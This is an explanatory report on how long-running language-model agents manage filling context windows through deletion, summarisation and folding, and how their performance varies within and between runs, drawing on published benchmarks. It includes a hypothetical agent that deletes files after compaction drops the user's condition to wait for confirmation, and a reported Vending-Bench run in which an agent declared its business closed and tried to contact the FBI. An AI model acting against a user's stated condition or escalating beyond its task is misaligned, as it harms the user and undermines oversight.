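# Memory limits, context compression and nondeterminism in long-running language-model agents

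## What is a long-running agent, and what does instability mean?

A language-model agent is a program that gives a language model a task and some tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and lets the model choose one action after another until the work ends. Companies use such agents to write software, run experiments and search documents. A run is one attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the last action. A run's trajectory is the full record of what the agent did and saw.

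Models take in text as tokens, units of roughly a short word or part of one. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 tokens with about 60 to 80 English words. Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle in a single call. A run is long, for the purposes of this report, when its trajectory outgrows that window and must be shortened before the agent can continue. Running time is a poor guide to this, because an agent that waits all night for one program to finish may add only a few lines to its trajectory, while an agent that reads through source files can fill a window in a few hours.

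### The agent loop

The model only turns text into more text. The harness, the program around the model, does everything else. It builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using the example of a user who wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file.

The harness first assembles the context, which is the text the model will receive. In Codex, the context starts with a system message, tool definitions and general instructions. These are followed by the permissions (which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask first), any standing instructions from the user, the current working directory and, last, the request for a diagram. The model processes all of this text and generates new tokens, which form either a closing message for the user or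 a tool call. In Bolin's example, the model first calls a shell command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the call and its output to the context, and queries the model again with the longer text. The model can now propose an edit, which the harness also carries out before appending the result. The loop repeats until the model replies without a tool call. A single user request can set off hundreds of these steps.

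The model keeps nothing between calls. Its weights stay fixed during the run, and each call starts with only the text the harness sends. Bolin describes Codex's requests as "fully stateless", since each one carries the whole conversation so far. OpenAI also lets developers refer to an earlier response instead of resending everything, but that only changes where the text is stored between calls. Prompt caching doesn't provide memory either. It makes a call cheaper by letting the server reuse computation from a previous call, as long as the new context begins with exactly the same tokens. The cached text still takes up the same room in the context window, according to *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation.

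Files on disk persist between calls, but their contents reach the model only when a tool call reads them into the context. So an instruction from step 1 can influence step 200 only if the instruction, or a paraphrase of it, is in the text the harness sends at step 200 or in a file the agent opens. The same is true of the model's own reasoning, which many models write out before they act. Anthropic's API removes that reasoning from earlier turns on older models and keeps it by default on newer ones, so two agents with the same visible history may have different amounts of their earlier reasoning in context.

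### How the window fills

Nearly everything counts against the context window, including the system prompt, tool definitions, every message, every tool result, and the output the model is about to write. A worked budget shows how fast this adds up.

Take a model with a window of 200,000 tokens. Suppose that the system prompt and tool definitions take 20,000, and that each step adds 3,500 (a little reasoning, a command, the command's output). The harness starts compaction, which replaces the earlier history with a summary that a model writes, once the context reaches 80% of the window, or 160,000 tokens. After n steps the context holds

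20,000 + 3,500 × n tokens,

and this reaches 160,000 at n = 40. If the summary takes 5,000 tokens, the run resumes at 25,000 and has 135,000 to go, which is enough for about 39 more steps.

| After step | Tokens in the context | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | makes the first call |
| 20 | 90,000 | carries on |
| 40 | 160,000 | first compaction, back to 25,000 |
| 79 | 161,500 | second compaction, back to 25,000 |
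| 391 | 161,500 | tenth compaction, back to 25,000 |

A 400-step run therefore has ten compactions. At step 400, the model works from the exact text of the last eight steps and a 5,000-token summary of the other 391, which originally came to almost 1.4 million tokens. Because each summary draws on the one before it, anything the agent learned at step 10 has by then been rewritten ten times.

The worked budget stops at 80% of the window because the call that writes the summary has to read the full history and still have room to write. A single step can also add far more than the average, for instance when a tool returns a complete build log. If the input alone exceeds the window, Anthropic's interface rejects the request, and if the model reaches the limit while writing, the output stops there. The usual setting is somewhat higher than 80%. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* gives 90%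 as the default for Docker's own agent harness and shows 80% as an option. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the common range at 90 to 95%.

The 3,500 tokens per step are an assumption, and real agents vary widely. Some of the runs by Salle and colleagues used the same 160,000-token threshold. On PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents reimplement machine-learning papers, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about once every 15 to 25 steps. With the overheads assumed above, that would mean 5,400 to 9,000 tokens per step. Averaged over the benchmarks, a run had about 28 compactions with GPT-5.3-Codex (a few very long runs raise this figure), 15 with GPT-5.4, 5 with Claude Opus 4.6 and only one with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The Gemini model took fewer steps and often stopped early, and its median tool output was 26 characters, compared with 918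 for Opus. How often compaction happens therefore depends on how the model carries out a task as well as on the size of its window.

Context windows have grown. Anthropic now lists one million tokens for its recent models, from Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 up to Opus 5.5 and the small Haiku 5.5, and 200,000 for the others. *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens for OpenAI's flagship, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Many Gemini models take a million or more, according to Google's *Long context*. With a million-token window and no other changes, the first compaction in the worked budget would come at step 223, and the 400-step run would have only one. A run would need 2,300 steps to reach ten again. Cost is another reason to keep the context smaller, because OpenAI doubles the input price of the entire request once it exceeds 272,000 tokens.

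### How long agents run now

Most agent runs are short. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that the median turn in Claude Code, its coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds. A turn is the work between a user's message and the agent's final reply. The longest turns were getting longer, however. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, and those figures predate the models released the following summer and autumn.

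The evidence for single runs far out in that tail is mostly what companies report about themselves. In OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, a developer describes an experiment in which GPT-5.3-Codex worked on a design tool for about 25 hours without interruption, starting from an empty repository. It wrote about 30,000 lines of code and used about 13 million tokens, though that total may well count the same history many times because every call sends it again. Outside the laboratories, Digiday's *At S4 Capital's Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days* quotes an executive at a marketing company on coding runs of 36 to 48 hours. He says the agents made no mistakes, but his word is the only evidence for this.

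Larger figures usually combine the work of many agents running at once. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude, "working largely autonomously", produced a computer-checked proof in 11 days. A swarm of agents did this work, and according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, they used about six billion output tokens, enough to fill a million-token window six thousand times. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the company's heaviest Codex users generate more than 60 hours of agent work per day, which is possible only because their agents work in parallel.

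It is also easy to confuse the time an agent takes with the time a person would have needed. In the same analysis, OpenAI used a language model to estimate that by May 2026, 25.6% of sampled individual users had given Codex at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. OpenAI calls these estimates directional. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives task lengths in human hours, reporting that OpenAI's agents finish 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help. Neither figure measures how long the agents ran or how often their histories had to be shortened.

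### Two kinds of instability

Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up an old code base but to delete nothing until she confirms. For 40 steps the agent collects candidates for deletion and leaves them in place. A compaction then produces a summary that lists the candidates but omits the condition, and at step 45 the agent deletes them. This is an example of instability within a run, in which an agent loses information it had, departs from an instruction it had been following, or repeats work, such as retrying a repair that already failed. A single trajectory is enough to detect it, because the agent's behaviour is compared with its own earlier behaviour and its initial instructions.

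Salle and colleagues found that in the runs with the most compactions, GPT-5.3-Codex spent most of its time repeating the same tests and checks and rereading files. Perhaps the compactions made the model lose track of what it had checked. But the repetition could just as well have caused the compactions, because a model that tends to recheck its work takes more steps, and more steps lead to more compactions.

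Detecting instability between runs requires comparing at least two trajectories. For example, a model might attempt the same task ten times, with the same harness and starting files, and produce working code in only seven of the runs. This can happen without any forgetting. Some variation is harmless, since two runs can produce quite different code that passes the same tests. It becomes a problem when the runs differ on something the user cares about.

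Either kind of instability can occur without the other. A short task that never comes near the limit of the context window can succeed on one run and fail on the next. An agent that always gave the same answer to the same input could lose the same instruction at the same boundary in every run, and be wrong each time.

### Sampling and temperature

The most familiar source of variation between runs is deliberate. At each position a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token at random according to them. This drawing is sampling. The temperature T controls how random it is. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

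pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 these become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they flatten to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At temperature 0, by convention, the most probable token is always chosen. Developers cannot always choose this setting. GPT-6 Astra does not accept a temperature setting while its reasoning is on, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a documentation page for LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to many models. Temperature 0 also does not guarantee identical output, because of how servers carry out the arithmetic.

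A different token may change the phrasing of a chatbot's reply, but it can change which command an agent runs, and therefore the tool result and the context for every later call. If two runs that had matched so far always had a 99% chance of taking the same next action, the chance that they still matched after 400 steps would be less than 2% (0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018). The 99% is invented, but any fixed probability below 100% gives much the same result over enough steps.

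The two kinds of instability also interact at compaction. A compaction summary is itself sampled text, so two runs with identical histories up to that point can get different summaries, and one may keep the user's condition while the other drops it. If each summary keeps the condition with probability 0.95 and nothing restores it once it is lost, it survives the ten compactions of the worked budget in about 60% of runs. Forgetting within individual runs therefore also makes the agent's obedience to the user vary across runs. Divergence between runs in turn affects what each one forgets, because runs that diverge early take different numbers of steps and so reach compaction at different moments, with different material at risk.

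### pass@k and pass^k

A single success rate does not tell a user what to expect from several runs, and two measures fill that gap. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds. pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

If an agent solves a task with probability 0.8, the chance that at least one of three runs succeeds (pass@3) is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992, while the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is 0.8³ = 0.512. Pass@3 is the appropriate measure when a test suite can pick out a successful run. But when the agent acts on a live mailbox or a customer's account, a failed run does damage even if the other two succeed, so pass^3 is closer to what the customer experiences.

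For a whole benchmark, one has to compute these values for each task and then average them. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and solves each of the others with probability 0.6 also has a mean success rate of 0.8. Its pass^3 is 0.608, higher than the 0.512 of an agent that solves every task with probability 0.8, because all of its failures occur in half of the tasks.

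## Does an agent get worse as its context fills up?

An agent can get worse at its task long before the harness has to remove anything from its context. The decline appears in simple lookup tests as well as agent tasks, but context length is only part of the cause. At step 200, an agent has more text in its context than at step 20, but it is also working on a different part of the job and may have earlier mistakes in its history. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by changing one while holding the others fixed.

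### Where the information sits

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, tested how the position of information in the input affects a model's accuracy. They gave models 2,655 questions from real Google searches, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, and varied the position of the one passage that contained the answer. Accuracy was highest when that passage came first or last and lower in between. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when it received only the right passage and 56.1% when it received no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the right one in the worst positions, it did worse than with no passages at all.

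The Wikipedia questions require some reading comprehension, so Liu and colleagues added a task that needs none. The model received 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the partner of one of them. Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly, but GPT-3.5-Turbo was again least accurate when the pair was in the middle of the list. Putting the query both before and after the data made this lookup nearly perfect but barely helped with the Wikipedia questions.

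The U-shape looks less general in later work. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, with the answer placed at six depths. Models generally did best when the answer was near the end, and in long inputs they often did better when it was in the middle than at the start. That would be worse for agents than the original pattern, because the user's instructions are usually near the start. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 11 positions in a simple lookup task and found no notable difference between them. But when the same models had to copy a long run of repeated words with one odd word in it, they placed the odd word most accurately when it came early.

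One proposed cause is that models see too few long training examples in which the important information could be anywhere. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) tested this by training Mistral-7B, a small open model, on artificial questions about contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Some questions required information from a single segment of about 128 tokens, and others required combining two or more segments. The trained model lost much less information in the middle of its context. This is good evidence that training can reduce the effect, at least in a model of that size. Differences in training may also explain why the pattern varies so much between generations of models.

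### How long the input is

"Context rot" is a broader decline in which models become less reliable as the input grows, wherever the relevant text sits. Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a question whose answer was a single sentence in a long document. It kept the question and answer the same while increasing the surrounding text through eight lengths. The design is sensible, though Chroma sells retrieval software and so has a commercial interest in short contexts. Performance fell as the text grew in every experiment, and it fell faster when the answer was less similar in meaning to the question.

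Chroma also added distractors, sentences that look like the answer but are wrong. If the question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, a distractor might give a college professor's advice. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the loss in accuracy grew as the input got longer. Surprisingly, all 18 models did better when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed coherent essays. Chroma offers no firm explanation for this.

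A test on chat histories was closer to ordinary use. The models answered 306 questions twice, once from a full history of about 113,000 tokens and once from an extract of about 300 tokens that contained only the relevant parts. Every model did better with the extract. Turning on reasoning raised both scores but did not eliminate the difference. The difference was largest for the Claude models, largely because they tended to answer that the history lacked the necessary information when it was there.

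With the full history, though, a model has to find the relevant passage as well as reason about it. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) separates these two tasks. Across five models and tasks in mathematics, question answering and coding, performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even though the models could retrieve all the relevant information. A similar drop occurred when the evidence came right before the question. Failed retrieval and distractors therefore can't fully explain the decline.

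Competition for attention is another possible explanation. When a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, processes a token, it scores each context token it can draw on. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, with the same formula that gives the sampling probabilities at T = 1.

Suppose one relevant token scores 10 points higher than each of n irrelevant ones. Its attention weight is then e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n), or 69% with 10,000 irrelevant tokens, 18% with 100,000 and 2% with a million. These numbers are invented, and a real model computes many such sets of weights and can learn to separate the scores more sharply. But the example shows how even text that nobody would mistake for the answer could draw weight away from it. This could explain the drop without distraction, but a shortage of long training examples could explain it equally well. The evidence that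 distractors hurt performance is more direct, because Chroma added them deliberately and measured the effect.

### What the agent has already got wrong

Unlike these test documents, an agent's context contains much text that the model wrote itself. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when that text contains mistakes. They gave the model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns even the best model in this first experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its attempts.

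Some decline was inevitable because small risks of error add up over many turns, but the error rate per turn also rose. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carrying errors forward doesn't fully explain the rise.

To find out why accuracy fell over many turns, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, which points to an effect of length. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. They argue that this happens because a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and after a series of mistakes, another mistake is likely.

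Larger models handled long histories better, but not errors in those histories. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they still got worse as the share of errors rose. Reasoning before each answer did help with errors: Qwen3 models with thinking mode on stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong.

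That stability has two possible explanations, and the experiment does not separate them. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get the task right rather than to continue the pattern, or the models may have approached each turn afresh because their reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in the context. If the missing reasoning is what protected the Qwen models, agents built on Anthropic's newer models may not be protected, because those models keep earlier reasoning by default. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in three agent benchmarks, including one for web shopping, but the result for thinking models comes from one model family doing sums.

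### Longer contexts in agent tasks

The most detailed measurements for agents come from *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026), which adapted 15 office-style tasks, such as collecting exam dates from a course website and a mailbox and entering them in a spreadsheet. A program generated longer versions of each task by adding courses, announcements and emails while keeping the instructions the same. Task length, measured as the number of tokens an agent would need to read, ranged from 8,000 to 256,000. Each model attempted 75 task versions at every length, and code checked the final state.

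| Model (context window) | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (200K) | 96.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning (400K) | 72.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (1,050K) | 64.0% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking (130K) | 78.7% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

When a context outgrew the model's window, the harness cut off the oldest part, which affected the longest settings for Claude and DeepSeek. This truncation can hardly explain the decline for Gemini, whose window was four times as large as the longest setting. The growing workload is a bigger problem, because a mailbox with more emails also contains more exams to get right. Zeng and colleagues also found that beyond 96,000 tokens the number of tool calls stopped rising for most models, although there was more to read. Part of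 the decline therefore comes from agents that stop looking too soon.

*When Refusals Fail* (2025) separates the effect of longer context from that of extra work by adding padding to otherwise unchanged agent tasks. By the time padding reached 100,000 tokens, agents performed much worse, including on harmless tasks, even though their models had declared windows of one or two million tokens. The review *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes similar results for web agents, whose success rates fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task was placed inside a long interaction history. Traces of those runs showed that agents lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops, even though the relevant information was still in the context.

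All of these length experiments predate the models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in the summer and autumn of 2026. A million-token window clearly doesn't guarantee that a model can use a million tokens well, but the lengths at which the older models failed probably shouldn't be treated as limits for the newer ones.

Recent evidence also suggests that task difficulty causes some of the decline attributed to context length. *ProgramDistill* (2026) tested nine models on software tasks of increasing depth, where a deeper task requires more repairs that depend on one another. From depth 1 to depth 8, the mean score fell from 83.4% to 23.1%, while the median context per step grew from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens. But most of that growth had happened by depth 4, and scores kept falling afterwards. Scores also fell with depth among runs with contexts of similar length. Within a single task, runs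 with longer contexts did slightly better, if anything (a correlation of +0.11), perhaps because those agents had read more of the code.

### The vending machine

The case against a simple length effect began earlier, with *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a test from the company Andon Labs. The agent runs a simulated vending machine, which involves finding suppliers, ordering goods by email, setting prices and paying a fee of $2 a day. Each task is simple, but a run can last 2,000 messages and use about 25 million tokens. The harness gives the model only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, and the agent can store notes outside the context.

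Every model had runs in which its behavior broke down, often after a trivial misunderstanding. On the morning of a delivery date, the agent would assume that the order had already arrived, try to stock the machine, get an error and turn to something unrelated. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, noticed that it was still being charged the daily fee, and tried to report this to the FBI.

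Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model stopped making sales with the day its 30,000-token context filled up. If a growing context caused the models to stop selling, they should have stopped while it was still growing. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its context was full, whereas Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167.

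That correlation is weak evidence because it is calculated from nine averages, and leaving out Gemini 2.0 Pro raises it to 0.81. Even the higher figure would prove little, because a model that uses many messages per simulated day will tend to both fill its context and stop selling on an earlier date. The comparison also doesn't rule out forgetting, because the oldest messages drop out once the 30,000 tokens are full, and seven of the nine models stopped selling after that point. The evidence doesn't justify Backlund and Petersson's suggestion that the breakdowns do not stem from memory limits, but it does show that a growing context can't be the only cause.

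Past errors in the context may also make an agent worse. In its worst run, o3-mini began writing its tool calls as ordinary text instead of making them, and it made no working call in the remaining 1,300 or so messages. By the end, the history it could see must have been mostly the same mistake. This looks a lot like self-conditioning, although nobody tested that by cleaning the errors out of the history.

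Andon Labs has since released a second edition, in which agents face dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands over a full simulated year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In *Vending-Bench*, a conference talk, Petersson (2026) listed 2,000 turns for the second edition, compared with 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks on his slide. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs, and the best models earn a small fraction of the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could make. The new scores don't resolve the question about memory, because an agent could end with a low balance by forgetting orders or by bargaining badly.

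### When to compress

A harness that waits to compress the context until the window is almost full keeps every detail available until then, but the model may use those details poorly. Compressing earlier keeps the context short, but exact information is lost sooner and more often.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found that shortening the history made performance decline faster as tasks grew longer. Nine models, most of them small or old by current standards, carried out 2 to 32 dependent operations, such as updates to several account balances. With the full history, each doubling of the number of operations reduced the odds of success by about 36%. With a shortened history and the current state carried forward, the reduction was 50%. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, rather than the length of the context. But even 32 short operations presumably produced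 too little context for shortening to help much.

The vending machine gave the opposite result. When Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of history, it did worse with more. The tasks may explain the disagreement, since an agent can check its stock and bank balance again with a tool call, while in the account task a lost figure is gone. How early a harness can safely compress would then depend on how much of the lost information the agent can look up again. (A later section covers an experiment that varied the compaction threshold directly.)

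Past mistakes in the context are a reason to remove some material early. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns reduced self-conditioning in models that do not think before answering. An agent still needs to know that a repair failed, or it will try the same one again, but it may not need a record of the whole attempt. If length alone is the problem, deletion may not be necessary. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* proposes having the model recite the relevant evidence before solving the problem, which turns a long task into a short one.

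A threshold in tokens, which developers set by testing their model on the kind of work it will do, is easier to defend than one tied to the size of the window, which none of this evidence supports. With a million-token window, a trigger at 80% lets the context grow to 800,000 tokens. The agents in *When Refusals Fail* had windows of a million tokens or more and were already performing poorly by 100,000.

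## How is a history that no longer fits made shorter?

Most methods of context compression follow the same basic rule. After each step, the harness appends the agent's action and the resulting observation to the context. If the context is now longer than a budget of B tokens, a compressor shortens it before the next call. With hₜ for the context at step t, aₜ for the action and oₜ for the observation, the rule is

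hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + aₜ + oₜ, if this fits within B tokens,

hₜ₊₁ = C(hₜ + aₜ + oₜ), otherwise.

The plus sign means appending text, and C is the compressor, which may be a few lines of code that delete old messages or a language model that writes a summary.

C works on the current context, so the second compression starts from the output of the first and can't recover anything the first one removed. In *RECAP*, Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026) describe this for agents that compact several times. Each new summary covers and replaces the previous summary and the steps since then. Their harness copies only the original task prompt and the latest step word for word.

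### Deleting old text

The simplest compressor drops the oldest turns. It needs no extra model call and leaves the remaining text unchanged. But the oldest turns usually contain the user's request, so a harness should make exceptions. Docker's harness, for example, can limit the number of messages in the history but never removes system or user messages. The agent still loses the record of its own early work, including the contents of files it read and the reasons for its choices.

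A more selective method clears old tool results but keeps the calls. If the agent opened a configuration file at step 12, it can still see that it did so, but not what the file contained. It can recover the contents by reopening the file if nothing has changed it, but it can't repeat a test on code that it has since rewritten. Docker's version can also remove the arguments of old calls. Its token budget covers both arguments and results, and a placeholder replaces both when old calls exceed the budget. A separate setting shortens oversized results as they arrive by cutting out the middle. This keeps an error message at the end of a build log but loses one halfway through.

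Atlassian's *Agent Context Pruning* describes a more structured form of deletion in Rovo Dev, its coding agent. Rovo Dev removes the least valuable text first and stops as soon as the history is short enough. It removes large tool outputs before anything the user wrote, and can also remove tool inputs and intermediate steps. It keeps the beginning of the conversation and the latest exchanges. Rovo Dev replaces the conversation with a summary only if these deletions don't free enough room.

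Atlassian argues that deletion is instant and free, and that a capable agent already writes short progress notes as it works, so a second model has little to add. This is convincing for anything the agent wrote down. But if the agent used a number from a tool result without writing it down, the number is lost when the result is deleted. An instruction that the user adds halfway through a long session is also at some risk, because most of the pruning takes place in the middle of the history. Atlassian gives no measurements of how often either is lost.

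### Writing a summary

Compaction, unlike deletion, can condense the findings of twenty tool results into one sentence. But the agent loses the exact wording, the separate record of each call, and everything the compactor leaves out. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (Cim, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual reduction at 90 to 99% of the tokens.

What survives depends partly on the compactor's prompt. Jiang and colleagues print theirs in full. It is a research prompt, but short enough to go through item by item. It announces that the task is paused and that another agent will continue from a handoff summary, and then lists four things to include. Suppose that the user in the clean-up example added her condition, to delete nothing before she confirms, after the run had started. A good summary might then contain:

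- progress and key decisions: the agent has checked 30 files and marked 12 as unused;
- important context, constraints or observations: the user wants to confirm before any deletion;
- remaining work and next steps: check the other files, then show the user the list;
- data and references needed to continue: the paths of the 12 files.

The prompt also requires a concise summary and forbids tool calls. A compactor could fill in all four headings and still omit the user's condition, because constraints are grouped in one item with general context and observations. If "delete the unused files" then appears among the next steps, the agent has no reason to wait. If the condition had been in the original task prompt, this harness would have kept it automatically.

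In production, developers can also choose which model writes the summary. Docker recommends a smaller, cheaper one because the summary call comes when the context is largest, which makes it the most expensive call of the session. If that model has a smaller window, Docker's harness compacts early enough for the history to fit. At the default setting, an agent with a million-token window would compact at about 180,000 tokens instead of 900,000 if the summarizing model had a 200,000-token window. Docker also lets the user read the latest summary in full, so she has a chance to notice that her condition is missing.

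### Keeping the full text elsewhere

A harness can also save the old context to a file before replacing it. *Building an internal agent* describes a company's internal agent that does this. Its first version discarded old tool responses when space ran out, which worked poorly. The new version compacts the context when it fills 80% of the window, and saves the previous context as a file that the agent can read or search. It also saves messages of more than 10,000 tokens as files and keeps only their first 1,000 tokens in the context. After every message, the harness shows the agent how many tokens it has left and which files it can open.

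In this design, the agent can recover anything the summary omits, but it will look only if something seems to be missing. It will notice the gap when it needs an omitted file path, but not when the summary leaves out a prohibition. The developer is happy with the results, though most of the company's workflows never need a large context.

*Recursive Language Models* (2025) keeps long material out of the context from the start. The harness stores it as a variable in a Python session, and the model writes code to examine it. The code can print a passage, search for a word, or cut the text into pieces and send each to a separate model call. Only the output of the code enters the main context. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) uses the same design and limits each code block's output to 20,000 characters, so that one command can't fill the context window.

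The input stays intact, but the model sees only the parts its code selects. For example, a search for "delete" would miss an instruction to leave the old files alone. Over a long run, the code and its output build up in the context, so this method may only postpone compression.

### Letting the agent fold its work

A token threshold can trigger compression in the middle of a piece of work. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, let the agent choose a better moment by giving it two tools. The first, called branch, opens a temporary context for a subtask, such as finding the function that causes a bug. The agent works there and then calls the second tool, return, with a message about the outcome. The harness removes the steps in between and adds only this message to the main context. In one research task, four branches reduced a history of 107,000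 tokens to 6,000. The agent writes the message before it knows what later subtasks will need, so it may lose a useful detail that it came across by accident.

Models didn't fold well without training. They tended to do bulky work in the main context, or to finish a subtask and start the next one in the same branch. Sun and colleagues trained a 36-billion-parameter model with FoldGRPO, a variant of a common reinforcement-learning method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). In GRPO, the model attempts each task several times, and training makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely. FoldGRPO adds penalties for filling the main context, straying from a branch's subtask and making failed tool calls.

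The agents were tested on 150 research questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed collection of documents, and on the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

| Method and training | Window | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, GRPO | 327K | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Summaries, GRPO | 32K | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Folding, GRPO | 32K | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Folding, FoldGRPO | 32K | 62.0% | 58.0% |

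Sun and colleagues conclude that folding significantly outperforms summarization, but in their comparison only the folding agent got the extra penalties. When both agents had the same GRPO training, folding was ahead by six questions and seven programming tasks. That lead is too small to show that folding is the better method, although folding clearly works with a tenth of the window.

*FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) addresses another difficulty in training agents to compress their own history. Each summary changes what the agent sees afterwards, so the contexts it learns from keep shifting as its summaries change. FoldAct calculates the training signals for summaries and ordinary actions separately, and the researchers report stable training at about five times the speed.

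### Improving the compactor

In *ACON*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) improve the compactor's instructions without training any model. They run an agent on the same tasks with full and compressed histories, and select the tasks it solved only with the full history. For each of these, a language model compares the two contexts and explains what the compactor should have kept. A model then uses the explanations to write several new versions of the instructions, and the researchers keep the one that performs best on the selected tasks. An optional second round examines successful compressed runs to find which information the agent used, so that the compactor can leave out the rest.

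They tested this with GPT-4.1 on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in nine simulated apps. The agent solved 56.0% of 168 tasks with the full history but only 43.5% with a generic summarization prompt. The first round of rewriting raised this to 51.2%, and the second to 56.5%, with a peak context about a quarter shorter than that of the full history. On the hard tasks, however, the agent scored 39.7% with the full history and only 30.2% after both rounds. Runs also took about 23 steps instead of 16. Even the uncompressed contexts peaked at only about 10,000 tokens on average, so it's unclear how well the method would work in a run of several hours.

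Comparing successful and failed runs made very little difference. When the model was given only the failed runs, the first round still reached 50.6%, a difference of one task. Chance may be part of the reason. If an agent solves a task half the time whether or not the harness compresses its history, a quarter of paired runs will succeed with the full history and fail with compression. The model would then wrongly attribute those failures to the compactor.

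*ReSum* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained both a compactor and the web-search agents that use it. When the context is nearly full, the harness replaces it with the original question and a summary. The compactor, a 30-billion-parameter model, was fine-tuned on more than 9,000 summaries from a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web research questions, a 30-billion-parameter search agent scored 12.2% when the compactor had no special training, 16.0% with the fine-tuned compactor and 18.8% with GPT-OSS-120B itself. Without compaction, the agent had to stop at 32,000 tokens and scored 12.8%, so being able to search for longer did not improve its score when the compactor had no special training.

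Agents can also learn to work from summaries. During training, ReSum splits each of the agent's runs at the points where its history was compacted and gives every piece the same credit for the final answer. An agent trained this way scored 18.3% on BrowseComp, compared with 15.0% for one with ordinary GRPO training and the same compaction. The scores were 33.3% and 29.3% on a Chinese version of BrowseComp, and identical on the GAIA benchmark. Equal credit is crude because it also rewards a poor summary when the run succeeds despite it.

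RECAP provides a more direct signal. A good summary, Jiang and colleagues argue, should leave the agent's next actions as they would have been with the full history. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σₓ p(x) · ln(p(x) / q(x)),

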